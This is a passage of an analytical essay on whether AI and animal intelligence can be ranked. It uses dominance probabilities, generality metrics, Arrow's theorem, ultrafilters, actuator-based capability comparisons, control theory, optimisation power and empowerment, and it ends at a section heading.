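The online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns about superhuman AI, has a page called *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* The page says it is not, and accepts that more computing power won't always produce smarter AI and that greater intelligence won't always bring more power. But it points out that people reached the moon despite the many limitations of human intelligence, and that they are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a scalar quantity either. It argues that AI could be as far ahead of us, particularly since it lacks some of the limitations of biological brains.

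This is a good reply to critics such as Ernest Davis, whom the page cites. The idea of superintelligence doesn't require a scale, because one clear comparison between a machine and ourselves would be enough. However, the argument establishes only that such a gap is possible. The moon landing, like the Boeing 747, was also the work of many people with books and machines, so part of our lead over chimpanzees is the lead of one kind of society over another.

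The page doesn't explain what makes the comparison with chimpanzees clear. Dominance, the obvious candidate, is much too strict a criterion.

### How quickly dominance fails

Suppose two agents take k tasks. They never tie, each is equally likely to win any task, and the result of one task gives no information about the others. The probability that the first agent wins every task is (1/2)^k, and the second agent has the same chance. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore

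2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

Suppose two agents are equally likely to win each task, and the results are independent. The chance that one agent wins every task is 50% for two tasks, 25% for three and about 0.2% for ten. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and after ten tasks we could expect to rank only about ten of those pairs.

Real scores are correlated, though. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, roughly as in human mental tests. We can then split the gap between two people on each test into a general part that is the same on every test and a specific part that differs from test to test. At a correlation of 0.5, the two parts vary equally. One person wins every test if their general lead is bigger than their worst specific setback. The general lead and the k specific setbacks are independent and vary equally, so the lead is the largest of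 these k + 1 quantities with probability 1/(k + 1). Since either person could be the winner, the chance of dominance is 2/(k + 1).

If the correlation between tests is 0.5, one agent scores higher than the other on all ten tests in 18% of pairs, about 90 times the share for independent tests. At a correlation of 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found among language models, the share is about 38%. But such dominance still becomes rare as tests are added. With a hundred tests and a correlation of 0.5, only 2% of pairs would be comparable.

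A large overall gap between two agents makes it more likely that one dominates the other by winning every task. If the stronger agent has a probability p of winning each of k tasks, independently of the others, the chance that one agent dominates is p^k + (1 − p)^k.

| Stronger agent's chance of winning each task | 2 tasks | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
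| 90% | 82% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

### Why a few exceptions need not matter

A strict test of dominance would not even rank people above chimpanzees. A long enough list of tasks will include one, such as finding ripe fruit in a forest without equipment, at which a chimpanzee would beat most of us.

Commenters on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, discuss a similar case in sport. One argues that a 150-pound person will usually beat a 500-pound one at tennis, sprinting, soccer and almost anything else. Another replies that the heavier person would win at wrestling, which is probably true but hardly changes our view of who is the better all-round athlete. Among Olympic athletes, whose bodies suit different sports, the same question may have no answer.

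We can make this precise by limiting the weights. Suppose one agent leads another by 20 points on nine tasks and trails by 20 on a tenth. The first agent's weighted average is lower only if the tenth task has more than half of the weight. Anyone who agrees that no single task deserves that much can therefore rank the first agent higher without settling the exact weights.

This rule still leaves some pairs unranked. The family and the student both followed it when they chose between the shopping agents, since neither gave any task more than half the weight, but they ranked A and C in opposite orders.

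I think this is the best way to understand the claim about chimpanzees. People outperform chimpanzees on so many cognitive tasks, and by such wide margins, that only a very lopsided weighting of the tasks would rank chimpanzees higher. A machine could be ahead of people in the same sense and still fail at some things that children find easy. But the claim depends on which tasks are listed, and a list made up mostly of forest skills would give a different result.

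### Capability and generality

The calculations above treat easy and hard tasks alike. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) argue in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that we need to know how difficult the tasks are before we can tell how general an agent is.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two agents with the same average score on six tasks. The first gets something right on every task, which makes it look more general, but it makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets everything wrong in one of four subject areas. The second fails two tasks completely, but all its failures are on harder problems, and it does consistently well on easy ones. The researchers therefore call an agent fully general if it can solve all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

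To measure this, let ψ(h) be the proportion of problems of difficulty h that the agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Next, they multiply each success by its difficulty and add up the results:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is as small as possible when all the successes are on the easiest problems. Spread measures how far the agent departs from that pattern, and generality is its reciprocal:

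S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1/S

The table applies these formulas to four invented agents, on problems whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| 100% at difficulty 0, falling steadily to 0% at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
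| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version to compare tests with different ranges of difficulty. It runs from 1 for the first agent in the table to −1 for the last. The third agent, whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, scores 0.

We can rank any two fully general agents if we use the same measure of difficulty for both. The more capable agent solves everything the other solves, and perhaps more. As agents become less general, capability becomes a poorer guide to which problems they can solve, so we should expect more pairs that we can't rank.

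Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, other animals and machines. In one test, 496 people tried to find the best route through 23 mazes. About 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. No common factor explained more than about 12% of the variance in scores, yet some individuals were highly general. Factor analysis describes a group, so it would not have identified those individuals.

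In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to work out the missing letters in sequences. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some hard sequences that followed this kind of pattern but failed on easy ones that followed a different kind.

| Test | Who took it | Average normalised generality | Correlation between capability and generality |
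|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | People | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter sequences | People and programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | Rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Spearman suspected that the g factor was weaker among more able people. On the new measures, this would mean that more capable agents are less general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign of this. Across 13 analyses, the correlation between capability and generality was positive in ten and clearly negative in only one. They warn that the very high correlation for object recognition may come from the experiment's design, which covered a narrow range of difficulties.

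The weakness of this approach is that its results depend on how difficulty is measured. In one analysis, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into three species. By one measure, a flower is hard to classify if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. By another, it is hard if a decision tree needs many steps to classify it. For the same set of answers, the most capable program was a neural network by the first measure and a much simpler linear method by the second, and the correlation between capability and generality changed from −0.32 to 0.11. Choosing a measure is likely to be even harder when comparing people with machines, because what is difficult for people often differs from what is difficult for machines.

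### Tasks as voters

When tasks disagree about which agent is better, we could treat them as voters, each of which ranks the agents from best to worst. We would then need a rule for combining the rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of conditions that all seem reasonable. In terms of agents and tasks, the conditions are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
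- The result is always a total order, in which ties are possible but cycles are not.
- If one agent beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two agents depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any third agent.
- No single task is a "dictator", whose ranking of any two agents always prevails over all the others.

No rule can satisfy all five if there are at least three agents and a finite number of tasks greater than one.

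Majority voting across tasks can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three new shopping agents, D, E and F, rank in that order on restocking. The order is E, F, D on prices and F, D, E on meals. D beats E on two of the three tasks, E beats F on two, and F beats D on two, so each agent loses to another by a majority.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports real cycles of this kind in results for language models. The voters here are different measures of performance on the same questions, but the logic is the same. The table gives results for questions on formal logic. Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better.

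| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A search through sets of three measures found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks the condition about third agents. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus came third by average rank and GPT-3.5 came fifth. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already compared. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on speed and GPT-3.5 kept its place. This reversed their order in the overall ranking, with GPT-3.5 fourth and Claude fifth.

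### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Anyone who accepts partial rankings can drop the condition that the result must be a total order. Dominance meets the other four conditions. It works for any set of task rankings, ranks one agent above another whenever every task ranking does, compares two agents without regard to any others, and treats all tasks equally. However, it leaves pairs such as A and C unranked.

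Another way is to stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of rankings. Cycles occur only when the measures disagree in a particular pattern, which real tasks may not produce. Gordienko and colleagues studied several patterns that rule out cycles. In one, we can place the models along a line so that each measure ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the line might run from small models to large ones, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy highest somewhere nearer the large end. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then always produces a consistent ranking.

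The tests covered 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of measures. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in every case with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. So cycles are rare when the measures capture nearly the same thing, and voting is least reliable when they trade off against each other. A ranking of general intelligence would have to combine more varied tasks than these, so the results for accuracy alone may not carry over.

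Voting can still be useful when it doesn't produce a full ranking. In another collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking. On 21 others, one model beat every rival, although some lower-placed models formed a cycle. Of the remaining 19, 18 produced a shortlist, a smaller group whose members each beat every model outside it.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply if we can compare the sizes of differences across tasks. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) explains that the condition about third agents excludes this information, so a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 1,000. A weighted average of scores uses the sizes of the leads. It ranks all the agents without cycles, and adding a third agent can't change the order of the first two if the weights and scores stay the same.

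But an average only makes sense if a point on one task is worth a known amount on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that averaging benchmark scores assumes they all measure the same sort of thing. The household might be able to justify averaging by converting failures into money. Suppose running out of something costs it $6, missing the lowest price costs $2 and a bad meal plan costs $3. Over 100 attempts at each task, A's failures cost $280 and C's cost $530, so A is better for this household. No such common unit exists for proving theorems, recognising faces and calming an angry customer. Someone could invent one, but it would reflect what that person values.

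### Infinitely many voters

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* avoids Arrow's result by treating environments as voters, of which there are infinitely many. Each environment votes on whether agent A is more intelligent than agent B, less intelligent or equally intelligent, according to which earns more reward there. Arrow's theorem holds only for a finite number of voters, and in 1972 the economists Kirman and Sondermann showed that infinitely many voters can reach consistent decisions without a dictator.

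Their solution uses an ultrafilter, which is a way of deciding which groups of voters are big enough to win. It follows four rules:

- An empty group never wins.
- A winning group still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- If we divide all the voters into two groups, one of them wins.

Rankings based on an ultrafilter can't contain cycles. If A beats B in one winning group of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in all the environments the two groups share. By the third rule, those shared environments are also a winning group, so A ranks above C.

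The method needs infinitely many environments. With a finite number, we could divide a winning group in two, keep the part that wins, and repeat until only one environment remained, which would be a dictator. With infinitely many, this process need not end.

Alexander's ranking is therefore complete, since it orders or ties every pair of agents, but nobody can use it to compare two actual agents. Mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but it is impossible to construct an example. Suppose A does better in even-numbered environments and B in odd-numbered ones. Some ultrafilters make the even numbers the winning group and others the odd numbers, and there is no evidence to favour either choice. A ranks above B under every ultrafilter without a dictator only if A does better in all but a finite number of environments. The rankings that hold under all of these ultrafilters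 again form a partial order, which leaves very few pairs of agents ranked.

One of Alexander's theorems concerns the place in such a ranking of a team that acts exactly like A if its first observation is an even number and exactly like B if it is odd. The team's rank always equals A's or B's. If the environments that start with an even number form the winning group, the team ranks equal to A, regardless of how well it does in all the others.

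The method's advantage is mathematical convenience. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it because it could not prove the corresponding results for Legg and Hutter's measure. For choosing between real agents, the method replaces an arbitrary choice of weights with an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter.

### Whether a specialist can overpower a generalist

Two agents that can't be ranked by intelligence may still compete for the same thing, and one may win. In the simple model of such a contest in Armstrong's post, each agent has scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Armstrong imagines three AIs that would take equal effort to build. The table adds two other ways of combining their scores.

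| Social, spatial, scientific | Product | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 45 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 110 | 5 |

None of the three dominates another. Armstrong chose multiplication because Wei Dai, a commenter, had argued that an agent with a serious weakness would lose to a more general one. Multiplication penalises weaknesses, and a zero in any area means no power, but the specialist still comes out ahead. Armstrong concludes that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

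The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about effort. If the same effort could produce a generalist with 14 in each area, its power would be 2,744, more than the specialist's. The model also assumes that different kinds of intelligence are hard to combine. Armstrong supposes that merging a social specialist with a spatial one might give scores of only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205. If the merged AI kept both strengths, its power would be 50,000. Armstrong offers these numbers as an example of what might be true, not as measurements.

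Dai's main objection is based on evolution. People can become chemical engineers or programmers, although evolution never produced a species specialised in either. If specialised minds were an easier way to do such work, we might expect them to have appeared first. Armstrong replied that most animals are highly specialised, and that much of human power comes from each generation building on the last. A more direct argument for generalists in the same discussion is that they can search for the easiest way to succeed, while a narrow agent has only one way.

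The record of AI since 2014 gives some support to Dai's side. Armstrong pointed out that programs had mastered chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! without general intelligence, and that AI researchers had made very little progress towards it. Individual language models have since become good at many tasks, which suggests that breadth is easier to achieve than it seemed. This doesn't show that a general system would beat a specialist in a contest, since the specialist may still be far better at the one skill that decides it.

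One commenter observes that even a purely narrow tool becomes something like Armstrong's specialist when a person uses it. In the model, a tool with scores of 0, 0 and 100 has no power. But if a person who scores 10 in each area can use it without any loss, together they score 10, 10 and 100. Their power is 10,000, ten times what the person had alone.

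## The proposal to judge capability by the actuators an agent needs

A person gets better results with a powerful tool, although their mind stays the same. Any comparison based on results therefore has to account for equipment. One proposal does this by choosing a goal, restricting what the agents may use to reach it, and seeing which of them still succeed.

The proposal has no settled name and seems to have no founding paper. The closest worked-out theory comes from robotics, where researchers study how little equipment a machine needs to complete its task.

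One motive for the proposal is to avoid counting an agent's equipment or other resources as intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a large fortune seems to qualify as part of it. A billion US dollars would help anyone, in any job and any country, from 1900 to 2020, which is already a wide range. The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* considers the reply that the money would have been useless to anyone before about 1700, whereas intelligence would have helped. But some things we count as part of intelligence, such as knowing when American presidents were born, are useful in far fewer situations than the money. So breadth of use doesn't distinguish intelligence from resources. Legg and Hutter's formula, which counts actuators as part of the environment, also doesn't show what an agent can do with particular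 equipment.

The other motive is to replace "How smart is it?" with a question that can be answered. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether an agent using only a telephone got a parcel across town in two hours.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang quotes Legg and Hutter's objection to judging intelligence relative to the resources an agent uses. The objection applies little to this proposal, which limits what an agent can do to the world but not how much it can think. The proposal also doesn't deduct points for using resources, since every agent works under the same limits.

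### Sufficient sets and minimal sets

To state the proposal exactly, we fix a goal, a time limit T, a required probability of success p and a list E of the actuators on offer. We also keep the environment and the agents' sensors the same throughout. For each agent X, we then write down every actuator set with which it succeeds:

Suff(X) = {U ⊆ E : using only U, X reaches the goal within T with probability at least p}

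Agent X is at least as capable as agent Y for this goal if every set that suffices for Y also suffices for X:

X ≥ Y exactly when Suff(Y) ⊆ Suff(X)

If each agent has a sufficient set that the other lacks, we can't rank them.

The list of actuator sets can be long, since ten actuators form 1,024 possible sets, counting the empty one, and 20 form more than a million. We can shorten it if agents may leave actuators unused, because an agent that succeeds with a telephone will then also succeed with a telephone and a car. We then only need to record the minimal sets, those with which the agent succeeds but would fail if any actuator were removed. Every other sufficient set is a minimal set with extra actuators added. X ≥ Y exactly when each of Y's minimal sets contains one of X's.

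*A Mathematical Theory of Co-Design* (Censi, 2015) uses the same order to compare the resources that engineering designs require. Its minimal solutions form an antichain, a collection in which no two members are comparable. Here, that means no minimal set contains another.

An extra actuator can make an agent fail even if the agent is free to ignore it. Suppose an agent succeeds with a telephone alone, but always takes a car when it has one and gets stuck in traffic. It succeeds with {phone} but fails with {phone, car}. Its minimal sets no longer determine the full list of sets with which it succeeds, so the tester has to try the larger sets too.

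A tester also has to estimate probabilities from a limited number of trials. Suppose p is 90%, and the tester passes an agent that succeeds in at least 18 of 20 trials. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 90% passes only 68% of the time, while one whose true rate is 80% passes 21% of the time. With many actuator sets to test, a few such errors are likely, and a single one can make two comparable agents look incomparable.

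### Getting a parcel across town

Suppose the goal is to get a parcel from an office to an address across town within two hours, with at least 90% probability. The available actuators are a phone, a keyboard connected to the internet, and a car. Four hypothetical agents try every combination of these actuators.

| Agent | How it can do the job | Minimal actuator sets | Sufficient sets, out of 8 |
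|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Phones a courier, books one online, or drives | {phone}, {keyboard}, {car} | 7 |
| Driver | Drives, but doesn't know how to book a courier | {car} | 4 |
| Clerk | Books a courier online, but can't drive and is hopeless on the phone | {keyboard} | 4 |
| Newcomer | Drives, but has to phone for directions | {phone, car} | 2 |

The dispatcher dominates the other three because any set of actuators that suffices for one of them also suffices for the dispatcher. The driver dominates the newcomer. The driver and the clerk are incomparable because the driver needs the car and the clerk needs the keyboard. The clerk and the newcomer are also incomparable, even though the clerk has twice as many sufficient sets.

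The ranking holds only for these conditions. If the time limit falls to 45 minutes and no courier can come that quickly, the dispatcher has to drive. The only minimal set for both the dispatcher and the driver is then {car}, so they tie. The clerk fails with every set.

The dispatcher also depends on a courier with a van to move the parcel. In a town without couriers, the dispatcher would again be no better than the driver. Supporters of the proposal can reply that the couriers were available to all four agents, and that knowing how to enlist them is part of what we want to measure. That seems right as long as the couriers would treat every caller alike. If the courier firm knows the dispatcher's voice and lets only regular customers pay later, the dispatcher has an advantage that isn't on the list of actuators. A fair test would give every agent the same account, money and reputation as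 well as the same phone.

Each actuator set is in effect a separate task that the agent passes or fails, such as delivering a parcel by phone or delivering it by car. The proposal therefore orders agents by ordinary dominance over a carefully chosen list of tasks, which is why the order is partial. Adding goals makes the list longer. An agent that is better at deliveries may need more equipment than its rival to cook dinner, and the proposal doesn't settle how much each goal matters.

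### The price of a total order

To rank every pair of agents for a single goal, we can give each actuator a weight and compare the lowest total weight of actuators with which each agent can achieve the goal. The weight could reflect an actuator's price, how scarce it is, or how much harm an agent could do with it.

Suppose that at a city office, the phone costs 1, the keyboard 2 and the car 10. At a taxi depot, where cars stand idle, the car costs 1, the phone 3 and the keyboard 5.

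| Agent | Cheapest set at the office | Cheapest set at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 10 | 1 |
| Clerk | 2 | 5 |
| Newcomer | 11 | 4 |

The clerk comes second at the office and last at the depot. The dispatcher comes first at the office and ties with the driver for first at the depot.

This pattern holds for any two agents X and Y. If X dominates Y or ties with it, Y's cheapest sufficient set also suffices for X, so X never pays more than Y at any prices. Otherwise, some set U suffices for Y but not for X. Suppose each actuator in U costs 1 and every other actuator costs more than all of U. Provided that X may leave actuators unused, it must need at least one outside U, since otherwise U would suffice. X therefore pays more than Y. So one agent ranks at least as high as another at all possible prices exactly when the proposal already ranks it that way. If the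 proposal leaves a pair unranked, their order depends on the prices chosen.

Counting actuators still involves a choice of weights, because it gives each actuator the same weight. The count also depends on how we divide the equipment. If a car and a keyboard each count as one actuator, the driver and the clerk both need one. If we count the steering wheel, accelerator and brake separately, the driver needs three. If we count each key separately, the clerk may need 25 to fill in the order form. If the newcomer's car has a built-in phone and we count it as part of the car, the newcomer needs only one.

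Dominance is less sensitive to these decisions, but they can still change it. Suppose we list the car's reverse gear separately. The driver plans ahead and never needs to reverse, while the dispatcher always does. Then {car without reverse} is enough for the driver but not for the dispatcher, so the dispatcher no longer dominates. A finer division can remove a ranking but can't create one, because it adds new sets to the test and keeps all the old ones.

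### How roboticists compare machines

In *On Comparing the Power of Mobile Robots* (2006), O'Kane and LaValle ask which sets of sensors and actuators enable a robot to complete its task. They treat a robot as a collection of basic components and compare robots by what each can find out about its situation as it acts, which gives a partial order. In another 2006 paper, *On Comparing the Power of Robots*, they show that this order is directly related to which tasks the robots can complete.

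*Dominance and equivalence for sensor-based agents* (2007), a version for AI researchers, informally describes dominance as one agent's ability to "simulate" another. For example, a robot with a compass can work out how far it has turned by comparing two readings, so it can imitate a robot that measures only its turns. The second robot can't imitate the first, because it doesn't know which way it was facing to begin with.

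*A Theory for Comparing Robot Systems* (O'Kane, 2007) applies its theory to a robot that has a complete map of its surroundings but doesn't know where on the map it is. The robot has to move around until it can work out its position.

| The robot's equipment | Can it work out its position? |
|---|---|
| Instruments that measure distance travelled and angle turned | Yes |
| Compass and contact sensor | Yes |
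| Instrument that measures angle turned, and contact sensor | No |

O'Kane gives a method that works for the first two robots and proves that no method exists for the third. Together with the dominance relation, these results determine which of 15 robot models can complete the task.

O'Kane and LaValle compare equipment, assuming that each robot makes the best possible use of what it has. The proposal compares agents that have the same equipment and may use it badly. The first comparison is useful for the second because it is only fair to blame an agent for failing if another agent could have succeeded with the same equipment. O'Kane's third robot, for example, will fail however intelligent the program that controls it is.

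Robot designers often start with a goal and look for the equipment to achieve it. In *Robot Design*, Nilles, Shell and O'Kane (2018) imagine ranking robots from the bottom up, starting with a useless robot that has no sensors, actuators or memory. As designers add components, the robot at some point becomes able to do a task, but researchers don't yet understand well where those points lie. Many of the calculations are also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but Nilles and colleagues argue that restricting the problem often makes it manageable.

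They also point out that a program that optimises the number and position of a robot's legs will never produce a design with wheels. Similarly, a set of actuators is minimal only relative to the list we started with. If that list leaves out a bicycle, no test will show that the newcomer could have delivered the parcel on one.

Real equipment also comes in different amounts, so there may be trade-offs even when the list is complete. Censi gives typical figures for eight kinds of battery. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 watt-hours of storage and has to complete 10,000 missions, each using one charge cycle. By Censi's formulas, a lithium-polymer battery would weigh 4 kg, but the robot would need 17 of them over its lifetime, at a total cost of $6,800. A nickel-hydrogen battery would weigh 22 kg, but one would last for all the missions and cost about $95. Neither choice is better on both weight and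 cost, so Censi's method returns the whole antichain of best trade-offs and leaves the choice to the engineer. If we ask for more storage or more missions, the requirements can only stay the same or rise.

Minimality can apply to minds as well as bodies. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) looks for the simplest internal system, or "robot brain", that can solve a given set of tasks. It calls a system minimal sufficient if taking anything away would make the tasks unsolvable. The proposal measures only the equipment an agent needs, which could be a lot even if its brain is minimal in this sense, or very little because its brain is large and complicated.

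### What is reachable at all

The reachable set contains every state of the environment that some sequence of allowed actions could bring about. If the goal is outside this set, every agent with those actuators will fail, so the test can't distinguish between them.

For some simple systems, we can work out whether everything is reachable. Imagine a cart on a straight track. Its state x consists of its position and its velocity, and at each step the state changes according to the rule

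x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

The matrix A describes how the state changes if nobody interferes. Its first row sets the new position to the old position plus the velocity, and its second row keeps the velocity the same. B describes which part of the state the actuator affects, and u is how hard the agent pushes.

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for systems of this type. For a state of two numbers, we put the columns B and AB side by side and find the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. If the rank is 2, the agent can steer the cart from any state to any other. For a state of n numbers, the matrix has the columns B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and its rank must be n.

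| What the actuator changes | B | AB | Rank | What the agent can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | Position and velocity |
| Position only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | Position, but not velocity |

To move a stationary cart 6 metres and stop it there, an agent with the velocity actuator first pushes with a strength of 6. The velocity becomes 6 while the position is still 0. The agent then pushes with −6, and during that step the cart moves 6 metres and ends with a velocity of 0. With the other actuator, the agent can shift the cart along the track at each step but can never change its velocity, so it can't stop a cart that is already rolling.

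Both agents have one actuator, but only one can reach every state, so the number of actuators is a poor guide to which states an agent can reach. The agent that can reach every state controls both velocity and position with its one actuator because, in its environment, velocity affects position at the next step.

Kalman's test allows pushes of any strength, but real actuators have limits. If no push can be stronger than 1, the same journey takes at least five steps instead of two: two pushes forward, one step without a push, and two pushes back. With a time limit of four steps, no agent can reach the goal, although the system still passes the test.

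*Interface-bound agents #2*, a blog post by billjackson7, uses the same equation to separate an agent's choices from its interface, which consists of its physical sensors and actuators. Everything else the agent does is estimating the state of the world from its sensor readings and choosing what to send to its actuators, so billjackson7 finds no separate place in the model for "raw intelligence". The division is neat, but it mostly moves intelligence into estimating and choosing, which an agent can do very well or very badly.

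The post also suggests that in a non-linear system, where effects aren't proportional to causes, better choices can enlarge the reachable set. On the definition used here they can't, because the reachable set already includes whatever the best possible choices would bring about. Better choices only help the agent get to more of it. (The post warns that its writer is new to control theory and may have some details wrong.)

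A goal can be reachable even if no agent can reach it reliably. Some sequence of key presses will open a safe with a million possible codes, but an agent that doesn't know the code and has time for only ten attempts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it, however intelligent the agent is. O'Kane's third robot has a similar problem because it lacks information about where it is. Before we treat a failure as evidence about an agent, we need to know that its actuators were adequate and that its sensors could have given it enough information.

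### How unlikely the result was

So far, an agent either succeeds with an actuator set or fails. One way to measure degrees of success comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. In a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how likely a random process would be to produce a result at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that probability:

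optimisation power = log₂(1 / probability of a result at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one it got, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1/4, and the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation. When there are infinitely many outcomes, we can't count them, so we need a default distribution for how likely each one is without the agent's intervention.

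A variant counts sequences of actions instead of outcomes. Suppose the courier's automated phone line asks ten yes-or-no questions, which the caller can answer in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Eight of the questions need a particular answer to get the parcel to the right address, and the other two make no difference, so four sequences succeed. The probability that random answers would work is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the optimisation power is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If we counted only two outcomes, delivered and not delivered, and treated them as equally likely, the same success would score 1 bit.

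This measure suits the proposal because it gives less credit when the equipment makes success easy. Suppose the courier changes the phone line so that a "yes" to the first question repeats last week's delivery, whatever the caller says afterwards. At least half of all sequences then succeed, so the same delivery is worth no more than 1 bit. Adding a pointless question doesn't change the delivery's value, because it doubles both the number of sequences and the number that succeed.

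But the measure depends on what we count as one action. Suppose the driver passes 20 junctions with two exits each, and only one route leads to the address. The driver's success is worth 20 bits, compared with 8 for the phone call. In a driverless taxi with one button for the right address and one for a wrong address, success is worth only 1 bit. This is another form of the problem of dividing up the equipment.

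The bits also don't measure how hard the task was for a competent agent. Someone who understands the courier's questions will easily answer them correctly, while an agent that presses buttons at random will succeed about once in 256 calls and get the same 8 bits. Repeated trials would reveal that the second agent was lucky, but the measure alone does not.

Readers of the essay raised the related objection that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the agent made and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. One reader distinguished power, the effect on the world that others observe, from the effort of the search that produced it. An agent that made 256 calls may have had the same effect as one that made a single call, but we would call only the second capable.

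*How to measure optimisation power* considers a version based on attempts, in which a solution that would take a million random tries to match is worth log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. The post objects that it isn't clear what a million random tries would be, and that the number measures how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. A machine might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. That difference hardly matters for the parcel, which either arrives or doesn't, but it matters a great deal for goals that an agent can achieve to different degrees, such as making money or curing a disease.

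### How much an agent's actions can change

Empowerment is a measure of how much influence an agent could have, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions can send to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. We can think of the environment as a telephone wire from the agent to its later self. If the agent has a switch that reliably turns a visible lamp on or off, its later self can read one bit from the lamp, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state 11% of the time, its empowerment falls to about half a bit.

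*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026, working draft) uses a version of empowerment that measures influence on the environment itself. When actions have fixed, known results, this is the base-two logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. The courier's phone line accepts 1,024 sequences of answers, but if they lead to only four different results, the caller's empowerment over those results is 2 bits.

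The two versions can give different values. If the phone line plays the same closing message whatever the caller answers, and the caller never hears about the parcel again, the caller's actions decide what happens to the parcel but don't affect what the caller later observes. Empowerment is then 2 bits in the version based on results and zero in the version based on sensor readings.

Unlike the number of actuators, empowerment doesn't change when we divide the same equipment differently. A keyboard can produce the same messages whether we call it one actuator or a hundred. Empowerment could therefore describe how restrictive an actuator set is, if we specify the time available and which differences between results matter.

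However, empowerment can't be used to determine which of two agents is more capable. Because it is defined as a maximum over all ways of acting, two agents in the same situation with the same interface have the same empowerment, even if one delivers the parcel and the other never works out how to place a call. Empowerment resembles the reachable set in this respect, whereas optimisation power depends on what an agent achieved.

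More empowerment doesn't always improve the chance of reaching the goal, either. Csaky shows that an agent that only seeks empowerment can use it all on a "settable distractor", something it can control that has nothing to do with the task. A car radio with 64 stations offers 6 bits of control, while a button that sends for a courier offers only 1 (pressed or not), but an agent that has to get a parcel across town should still choose the button.

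## Whether few actuators limit a highly capable agent

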